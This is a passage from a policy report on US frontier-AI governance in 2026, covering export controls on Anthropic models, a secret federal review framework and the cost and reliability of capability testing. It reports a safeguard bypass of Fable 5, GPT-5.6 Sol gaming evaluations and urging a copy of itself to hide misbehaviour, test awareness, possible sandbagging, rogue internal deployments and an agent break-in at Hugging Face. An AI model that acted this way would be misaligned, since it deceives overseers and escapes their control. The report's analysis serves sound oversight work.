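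The trigger would also miss a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking, whereas the task list in the Biden order covered both abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of further gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials set narrow criteria, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

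### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both versions unless the company obtained a licence. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both versions off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

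Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, and the government has not published its own evidence. But if the account is right, the restriction was based on a capability that many products already on the market had.

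Commerce's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, rather than on Executive Order 14409, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Both uses were new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the directive exceeded the government's statutory authority. The Brennan Center added that the executive order gives Commerce only a consultative role, and that the directive arrived before officials could have had the classified tests running.

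On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 restricted. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first, though only to some users. That order makes sense if officials cared more about who was using the model than about its safeguards.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised designated officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The order had invited companies to give much the same access voluntarily.

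### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026).

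OpenAI complied, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company presented the preview as a short-term step and the strongest path to a wider release. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

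The request resembled the part of the order about choosing trusted partners, but the framework was still more than a month from completion. OpenAI's statement cites no legal authority for the request. OpenAI's tests had put the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, below the "Critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's published safety framework. Outsiders can't tell whether the model was above the NSA's threshold, or whether the NSA had one yet.

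### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented it the next day to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, but did not plan to publish it.

Outsiders know about the framework from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a covered model is closed-source (its weights are not public), has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A group of officials from several offices runs the 30-day review, during which models stay in high-security environments with detailed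 access logs and limited employee access.

These reports suggest that the framework's definition is looser than the order's, which promised a threshold on a benchmark. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September cited one person familiar with the process as saying that the government was in effect relying on companies to know when they were making a new frontier model. It also reported that attendees at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so even the companies in the process were largely working from memory. There may be a precise classified threshold behind this vague description, but that is little help to a company planning a release.

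The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts such models after release. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending it to open models. The exclusion is a policy choice that isn't based on capability, since an open model can be as good at hacking as a closed one. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy argued that a voluntary review would have little influence over Chinese developers in any case. He described the framework as a way of cooperating before release, and expected a separate fight over access to Chinese models.

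*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. The order doesn't require anyone to announce a designation, so the public may never learn which models, if any, the NSA has designated.

| Date in 2026 | Act | Power behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | licence requirement for foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | export-control law |
| 26 June | exemption for certain partners using Mythos 5 | export-control law |
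| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | request from two White House offices |
| 30 June | end of the controls on both Anthropic models | export-control law |
| by 1 August | completion of the framework, which officials presented to companies on 4 August | Executive Order 14409 |

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these acts together created a de facto licensing system. It says no single step did so, but every developer could see from the export controls what might follow a refusal. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

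The legal objection to the "licensing" label is that the order doesn't make it unlawful to release a product without permission, as a licensing system would. An executive order can't create such a rule unless a statute already authorizes it.

The practical argument for the label is stronger. OpenAI agreed to its limited preview two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's product off the market. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that officials were also publicly urging Meta to join the other large developers in submitting models. These events very likely affected what companies thought they could refuse. But two restricted launches in a single month, both before the framework was finished, are weak evidence of a permanent system.

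The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. It objects mainly to the government's discretion. The Department of Defense had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and without public rules nobody can rule out that this influenced the export controls. Administration allies have denied that it did. The same worry applies to the choice of trusted partners. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) estimated that roughly 100 organisations had early access and found no published criteria for joining them.

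Smaller developers also complain that if customers come to prefer models the government has reviewed, a company that has never seen the framework is at a disadvantage, whatever the quality of its model. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published.

### How much needs to be secret

The government has good reasons to keep cyber tests secret. The tests consist of concrete tasks, such as breaking into a particular kind of software, so publishing them would give attackers a list of techniques that the government considers feasible and dangerous. Developers could also train a model on the tasks, which would raise its score without showing much about its general ability. Or they could train it to fail those tasks, to stay below the threshold while keeping the underlying skill. A secret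 test avoids these problems, at least until its contents leak.

Secret criteria can also be defended on grounds of speed, because officials can move a secret threshold within days of a surprising result, while Congress might take years to agree on a public one. The executive branch can act fast, as the Fable episode shows, with only three days between release and shutdown. But that speed came from export-control law, and the haste may explain why the government acted on evidence that Anthropic disputes.

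These arguments support hiding the test questions, and perhaps the scores. They give little reason to hide which kinds of capability count, how long the review takes or why a decision was made. De Mooy makes this point by citing older export controls. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that brought a product under control, but kept its assessment methods classified.

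OpenAI's published threshold is a closer example. A model reaches "Critical" if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every move. This definition tells an attacker nothing useful, but OpenAI could apply it and reached different results for different models. GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below the threshold. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra above it, and the company had slowed that release to add safety testing. The standard is not independent, because OpenAI both writes and applies it, but it shows that a cyber threshold can be public while the detailed tests stay private.

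### Proposed repairs

De Mooy would add a public screen alongside the classified test. Developers could use the screen, based on either compute or a published list of capabilities, to see whether to expect a review, while officials kept the detailed tests secret. She also wants developers to be able to predict coverage before a training run ends. Only a compute screen would make that fully possible, but it would be the same as Heim and Koessler's first filter and would miss the same efficient models.

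Her other proposals concern procedure and would work with almost any trigger. Each review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Officials would have to choose from a short list of outcomes and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed and the results.

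The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA's double role, interpreting the order as letting the agency's director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous, and could mean that the director only sets the threshold. The paper proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

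This looks like a cheap improvement, but the centres are only partly independent. They work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. They would probably be good at catching a technical error and less good at resisting political pressure from their sponsor.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could fix this without a new law. Once the department has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish them as an export control in an existing holding category for newly controlled items, making the criteria public and binding. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress would prefer that Congress act. They accept that the government should be able to block or suspend a dangerous model, but they want a statute to set the terms. The Center would also add court review.

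### What publication would not fix

Because the criteria were secret, developers couldn't predict or contest a designation, and smaller companies knew less than large ones. The scheme was also voluntary, so a company could decline to take part, and officials who wanted to compel one had to use export law. A published and binding capability test would remove most of these problems, but the Fable dispute raised others that would recur under any capability trigger.

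One question is whether to test the model or the system. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, so testing the model without safeguards would give the same result for both. Testing the systems might give different results, but Fable 5's result would depend on how well its safeguards held up, and a single new bypass could change it. The order refers only to models, so it leaves open how much credit a developer should get for its safeguards.

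The significance of the Amazon researchers' finding also depends on the point of comparison. They did get Fable 5 to produce an exploit, which might count against the model if the standard is what it can do in absolute terms. But the finding counts for very little if the standard is what the model adds to existing tools, provided Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, the range of attacks it enables, the effort it needs and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale of this kind would have given both sides a shared standard to argue from in June.

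The timing of the reviews is harder to fix. Officials reasonably asked for models that were nearly ready to launch, because an early version may be less capable than the finished product. But testing that late means a bad result arrives when delay would harm the developer most, and the developer may already have been using the model internally for months. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and Nolan reported that an unreleased model was partly responsible. A review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

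## How hard and costly is it to measure capability?

The Fable dispute was partly about what a model could do and how anyone would establish that. A single capability test can cost from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands in computing fees, and it usually takes specialists a week or more. Large developers can easily afford that. The harder problem is that the score depends on the tester's choices, so a law that attaches duties to a score has to fix those choices in advance or leave them to someone.

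### What an evaluation involves

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a set of tasks that serve as safe substitutes for harmful acts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses two kinds of task to evaluate hacking. In capture-the-flag tasks, the model has to break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, it has to chain many steps together. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, one for a 32-step attack on a corporate network and one for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

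The tester then has to get the model to do its best, which is called elicitation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, does this for software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Staff first try the model on a small practice set, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run it on a separate, larger set, with six attempts per task and about 1,000 in total. Each attempt has limits on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In theory this takes about a day, but it typically takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks turn out to need repairs and several people have to review suspicious attempts.

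A score means little without a comparison, so METR also pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks. It reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. The human baselines take a lot of labour. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that RE-Bench, a METR set of seven research-engineering tasks with an eight-hour limit, took 71 expert attempts. Baselines also go out of date as models improve, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks.

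When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how cheating was scored. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on the same scaffold, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR used its standard method, which counts cheating as failure. The figure rose to about 71 hours when METR discarded those attempts, and to over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A law that applied to models with time horizons above 40 hours would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol under the last two methods but not under the standard one.

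METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. This was a sensible expert judgement, but a statute that specifies a single score would not allow for it.

Ordinary errors can make scores too high or too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends reading the records of what a model did, because a score alone overstates ability when the model finds a shortcut and understates it when a tight budget ends an attempt early. Hugging Face notes that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of one customer-service benchmark.

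### Changing only the budget or the tools

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models a much larger budget than testers normally allow, 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The models could also summarise their earlier work and submit answers repeatedly. The extra budget made a large difference in mathematics and expert knowledge but almost none in coding or medicine. The mathematics result is shaky because it comes from 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

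The cyber results matter more for a dangerous-capability trigger. All ten models AISI tested on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from AISI's earlier work with the security firm Irregular, reported that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gave the example of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold.

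A law that covers models which "can" perform a task has to specify the budget. AISI's attempts at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A serious attacker would pay that, which suggests that a cyber trigger based on a 2-million-token test would be far too lenient. The right budget also changes, because running a given capability gets cheaper over time, as the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* points out. An attack that is too expensive this year may be affordable next year with the same model.

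AISI sometimes sets a low token budget on purpose. In its time-horizon work, it capped attempts at 2.5 million tokens because without the cap the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. It accepted that this understated what they could do. Such a cap is reasonable for comparing models, but a legal trigger needs a measurement closer to a model's full capability.

The evidence on scaffolding is more mixed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected leaderboard results in which the same model scored very differently under different scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a controlled comparison of scaffolds on general assistant tasks and found gaps of up to 28 points. On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold, although Starace had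 predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by contrast, found that the choice of scaffold had little effect. It ran three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks under three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model. If about half the attempts succeeded, 0.3% would mean that scaffolds typically scored within about three percentage points of their average. That difference is small but still enough to matter for a model near a legal threshold. Kimi K3 also used twice as many tokens per solved task under one scaffold as under another, so a tight token limit could lower its score more under the less efficient scaffold.

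These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds, with higher scores meaning closer agreement. The score was 0.85 for a benchmark on reproducing scientific results but 0.15, with wide uncertainty, for one on web browsing. A regulator could require everyone to use one scaffold, but this would favour some companies. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that, on web tasks, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct.

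| What changed | Test | Effect on score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| budget, 1 million to 10 million tokens | FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | +11.7 points on average | McFadyen and colleagues |
| budget, 64,000 to 5 million tokens | Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | +11.9 points on average | McFadyen and colleagues |
| budget, 16 million to 30 million tokens | SWE-Bench Pro, coding | +0.3 points on average | McFadyen and colleagues |
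| standard scaffold to Claude Code | SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% to 55.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| scaffold | GAIA, middle difficulty, Claude Opus | up to 28 points | Starace |

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing a model under several scaffolds to assess the model itself, and testing the actual combination of model and scaffold to assess a deployed system. If a rule is triggered by what a model could do in someone else's hands, the model's best result across several scaffolds seems more relevant than its average.

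### Error near a legal line

Suppose a law covers any system that succeeds on at least 50% of a certain kind of dangerous task, and a particular system has a true success rate of 45%. The tester picks 40 tasks at random and runs each once. The system will solve 18 on average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 3.1, so it has about a 32% chance of solving the 20 or more needed to reach the threshold. With 400 tasks, the average is 180 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the chance of solving the required 200 or more falls to about 2.5%.

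Tests would also often miss systems that should be covered. A system with a true rate of 55% would fall below the line in about 21% of 40-task tests. If its developer could commission three such tests, each with fresh tasks, and submit the lowest score, the system's chance of escaping coverage would rise to about half.

Many test sets have closer to 40 tasks than 400. AISI's capture-the-flag suite has 71, and with that many, the 45% system would score above the threshold about 20% of the time. Repeating the same tasks helps only to a limited extent. On tasks that take a person about two hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third and failed every time on another third. More attempts average out the luck within each task, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

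Noise of this size shows up in practice. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 27 points, but some of that change could be noise, because repeating another model's test with no changes moved its score from 73% to 87%.

A law could deal with random error by specifying who gets the benefit of the doubt. It might treat a system as covered unless the developer shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 50%. With 40 tasks, the developer would then need a score of 35% or less. With 400 tasks, a score of about 46% would be enough. A developer close to the line would therefore have good reason to pay for the larger test.

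Adding more tasks to a benchmark would not remove differences in scores that come from the testing method. Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when its scaffold changed, which moved it across this hypothetical line. Using four thousand tasks would have made both scores more precise without settling which one counts under the law.

### What a test costs

Most published prices come from academic benchmarks, and they cover computing fees but not staff.

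*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reported a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent (a model with its scaffold) through eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) found that running one demanding coding benchmark once cost more than $1,000 for two of three frontier models, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive.

| What was run | Computing cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| one hacking attempt at up to 50 million tokens | about $10 on average | AISI |
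| one agent on eight benchmarks | about $800 (median) | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| one agent replicating 20 research papers (PaperBench) | about $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| nine models on nine benchmarks, once | about $40,000 | Hugging Face |
| the same, eight times over | about $320,000 | Hugging Face |

At AISI's average price, five attempts at each of 400 hacking tasks would cost about $20,000. This is negligible for a company that spends $50 million or more on a training run. Writing 400 realistic tasks, keeping them secret and finding experts to attempt them would cost far more, though an evaluator can spread that expense over many models until the tasks become too easy.

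Staff costs are harder to estimate because the public bodies that test models also do other work. AISI has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has an operational budget of $15 million, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. According to the FAR.AI talk on evaluation costs, thorough and timely testing of new models might cost millions of dollars a year. A national programme on that scale would be cheap by government standards.

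Deeper assessments take much more than a benchmark run. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study from that spring in which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. A METR researcher also spent several weeks working inside Anthropic to see whether its monitoring of AI agents would catch severe misbehaviour.

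### Would every start-up have to test?

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in late 2024 after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argued that capability triggers would hurt start-ups most. If the law depends on what a model can do, every developer has to test every new model, and the article predicted that the cost would put many small companies out of business. Most of the money would also be wasted, because thousands of tests would be run on models that could be expected to pose no risk.

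The figures above partly support this argument. An $800 benchmark run would not bankrupt a company, but two weeks of specialist work for each release might, especially if a small firm releases a new version every month. A test costs a small company almost as much as a large one. But the argument applies only to laws that require every developer to take the full test. The early version of SB 1047 avoided this problem by exempting models well behind the frontier.

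The usual way to limit the cost of evaluation is a cheap first screen, and Transformer, like Heim and Koessler, supported using training compute as that screen. Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 1,000 new models a year and a full evaluation costs $50,000. Testing them all would cost $50 million. If a $500 screen sent only 30 models on to the full evaluation, the total would be $2 million, and developers would pay only $500 for each of the other 970 models.

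Screens based on capability have become more plausible since 2024. *PACE* (2026) used a selection of simple questions to predict models' scores on four expensive agent benchmarks. Its average error was under 4 percentage points, at less than 1% of the cost of the full tests. That saving is much larger than the two- to 3.5-fold reduction Hugging Face reported in April for methods that only leave out some agent tasks.

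PACE predicts general skill at agent tasks, though, and the same questions may not predict skill at hacking or biology. It also ranked about 15% of model pairs in the wrong order. A legal screen would therefore need a wide margin, and its questions would have to stay secret or change often to stop developers gaming them. With those precautions, the objection about start-ups looks weak, but a dangerous model could still score below the screen's threshold and go untested.

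### Capability is known only after training

A rule triggered by a model's capabilities can take effect too late, because some of the risk arises before training is finished. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this point in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper that favours regulating large AI companies rather than particular models. They expect some dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, to emerge during training, when they are also hardest to detect. There may not even be a definite answer to what a partly trained model can do.

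Developers can test partly trained versions of a model, known as checkpoints, but testing all of them would be expensive. Researchers have noted that evaluating the 2,464 saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of small models, could cost more than pre-training. Testing a frontier model a handful of times during training would be affordable, but the results could easily understate the finished model's capability, because reasoning training comes late and adds a great deal.

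Companies also use new models internally before they release them. In its spring assessment, METR found that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could hide a large one from an active investigation. It concluded that assessing a company at regular intervals looked much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing a single model at release.

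A capability trigger can work the same way if the law says when developers must test, for example at fixed points in training, before internal use and before release. But the law has to use something other than capability to decide which developers must test, and at that stage compute and spending are almost the only things anyone can measure. The results of the release test can also become outdated, because better tools can make a system more capable after release.

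### The reason not to look

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if discovering that its model is dangerous subjects a company to regulation, the company has a reason not to investigate and to keep quiet about anything it finds. They call this incentive perverse because the public currently depends on these companies for most of what it knows about the risks.

The company could stay under the capability threshold without lying or refusing to test. It could run a respectable-looking evaluation with a basic scaffold and 2 million tokens per attempt, then publish the score. AISI's results suggest that such a test could miss most of a model's hacking ability, and an outsider who saw only the score couldn't tell whether it had.

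Developers already report unwelcome findings. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra above its "Critical" cyber threshold and told METR about incidents in which its models had misbehaved. Companies also have other reasons to test, since they want to avoid a disaster and customers pay for capable models. This is somewhat reassuring, but current practice is a poor guide to how developers would behave if each finding brought new legal duties.

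The incentive to avoid testing largely disappears if the duty to test applies whether or not the company looks for dangerous capabilities. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer above the compute threshold must assess its models whatever it expects to find. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a spending threshold instead, such as $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A law could also presume that an untested model is covered, so that a developer couldn't escape the rules by not testing. Developers would still be tempted to test gently under any of these approaches. To remove that temptation, the law would need minimum standards for testing budgets and elicitation, or a tester who doesn't work for the developer.

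### Models that recognise a test

Test results are reliable only if a model behaves during the test as it would elsewhere. Recent models can often detect that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment with an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a closed test environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred one operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

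None of this shows that models deliberately fail capability tests. The more immediate concern is tests of conduct, because a model that recognises the test can behave well for it. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see. It said much cleaner results from a future model could be more worrying, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

A rule triggered by capability is less vulnerable to misleading test results than a rule about conduct, as long as models try their best when asked. If models began holding back, low scores would be much weaker evidence of safety, though high scores would still show capability unless the model had cheated. Testers can look for signs of holding back by reading a model's reasoning, and OpenAI gave METR access to that reasoning and to a version of the model without the usual safeguards. METR thinks ruling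 out more skilful evasion would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests do not provide.

### Who could do the testing

Few organisations can currently do this work. METR says it lacks the capacity to cover every notable release, and it has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published time horizon. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has announced agreements with developers for CAISI to test models before and after release, but CAISI has far less money than AISI.

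Keeping capability evaluations independent of the developer is also difficult. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust oversight.

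Illinois will be the first state to require outside checks when its annual audits of large developers begin in 2028. Developers will have at least 90 days after they first qualify before the requirement applies to them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. A developer can instead comply through an equivalent federal standard, but only if it requires audits at least as rigorous.

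The audit checks whether the developer complies with the law, which is easier to establish than what its models can do. An auditor may be able to confirm that a company ran the tests its framework promises without repeating them. Judging whether those tests were any good takes the same scarce expertise as running them, and there is no settled standard for doing so. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was still no rigorous science of AI evaluation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concluded in November that California still needs to strengthen its pool of evaluators and assessors.

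Illinois may need only about five to ten audits a year, since Ball and Ramakrishnan counted that many American companies at the frontier. Auditors also have until 2028 to prepare. A capability trigger with a low screening threshold would require more work from the same people. If 30 models a year needed full evaluation and each took two weeks, one team would need more than a year of continuous work to evaluate them, before any retests or disputes.

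## What would duties on deployed systems require?

Rules for deployed systems would require a company to test the product people use, limit what it can access, monitor its behavior and be able to switch it off. The main argument for such rules is that some dangers appear only after someone connects a model to tools, data or other models. But the rules would give evaluators even more to test, because companies can build hundreds of products on one model and change each of them every week.

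### Risks that come from the system

A company can make a system more dangerous without retraining the model. A model that writes attack code can do more harm if the system lets it run programs and connect to other computers. An office assistant that can make payments is riskier than one that only drafts emails. Allowing more inference compute or weakening safeguards can also raise the risk.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe two further cases, in which several models work together. Developers have been building systems that split a complex job into simple parts and hand them to many models at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask why dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel should be less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. Rules based on training compute in effect treat them as less dangerous. If a company runs a hundred copies of a model it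 trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, the total under the state laws is still 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the threshold. The paper doesn't measure how dangerous such a group would be, and many weak models may well fail at a task that one strong model can do, but testing one small model on its own couldn't settle the question.

In the other case, a developer has a powerful agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. Each might pass its own safety test, yet the agent could carry out a plan using facts from the weaker model. Testing whole products would catch this only if the developer had deliberately connected the two models, since that would create a new system to test. If the models were in separate products and the agent found its own way to query the weaker model, nobody would have tested the combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan use this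 example to argue for regulating the company as a whole.

### Six duties and the evidence for them

A law could place six duties on whoever controls a system. For each duty, inspectors need evidence they can check, and the company needs to know which events require retesting. The table gives one workable version.

| Duty | Evidence of compliance | What should restart testing |
|---|---|---|
| evaluate the system before use | a list of the exact configuration, with test records that an outsider can reproduce | a new base model, or a use the tests did not cover |
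| retest after material changes | a dated log of changes, with short test results for each update | a change on a published list, or too much drift since the last full test |
| limit access | permission settings, and records of attempts to get around them | new tools, new credentials or a much higher usage cap |
| monitor use | results from planted misuse, and the time staff took to respond | a different monitor, weaker filters or less human review |
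| log incidents | records that link each action to an account, a model version and a tool | an incident that reveals behaviour the tests missed |
| be able to suspend | timed shutdown drills | a plan to restart the system after a suspension |

Most of these restarts don't require repeating every test. If a company replaces its output filter, for example, it has to test the new filter but can keep its earlier results on what the underlying model knows about chemistry.

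### Testing the actual configuration

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation includes this kind of testing in its minimum conditions for a US federal law. Developers would have to test a "model or system" before it reaches the public and keep evaluating it afterwards. If the tests found dangerous capabilities, the developer would have to add safeguards that prevent people from using them.

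ARI's fuller blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would still cover only companies that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. So the word "system" affects what a covered developer must test, but it doesn't extend the rules to a firm that builds a dangerous product on someone else's model. The blueprint does recommend that the regulator eventually adopt a capability-based definition, with technical help from CAISI.

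A useful test report would name the model version, the company's instructions to it, its tools and permissions, the token budget and the safeguards. Readers would still have to trust that the tested version is the one now running. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty techniques for governing AI models while they run, using documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service. None of the four cryptographically signed its evaluation results, a step that would at least reveal later tampering. Special hardware can confirm which model produced an answer, but Ansari expected that building it into commercial AI services would take two to three years. Until then, inspectors would have to rerun a sample of the tests on the live system.

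The start of deployment is also not always clear. Companies often test a new version by sending it a share of their users' requests, or give selected customers a private preview. The EU AI Act exempts testing before release but not "testing in real-world conditions", and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) finds the boundary unclear for both practices. (CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Both supported or advised on the series that includes this paper.) The ARI blueprint avoids part of the problem by treating internal use as deployment. Duties that began only at public release would not have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face.

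For agents, it would make sense to require the evaluation before a new version gets real permissions, even if few people use it. A chatbot without tools could be given a lighter test.

### The material-change problem

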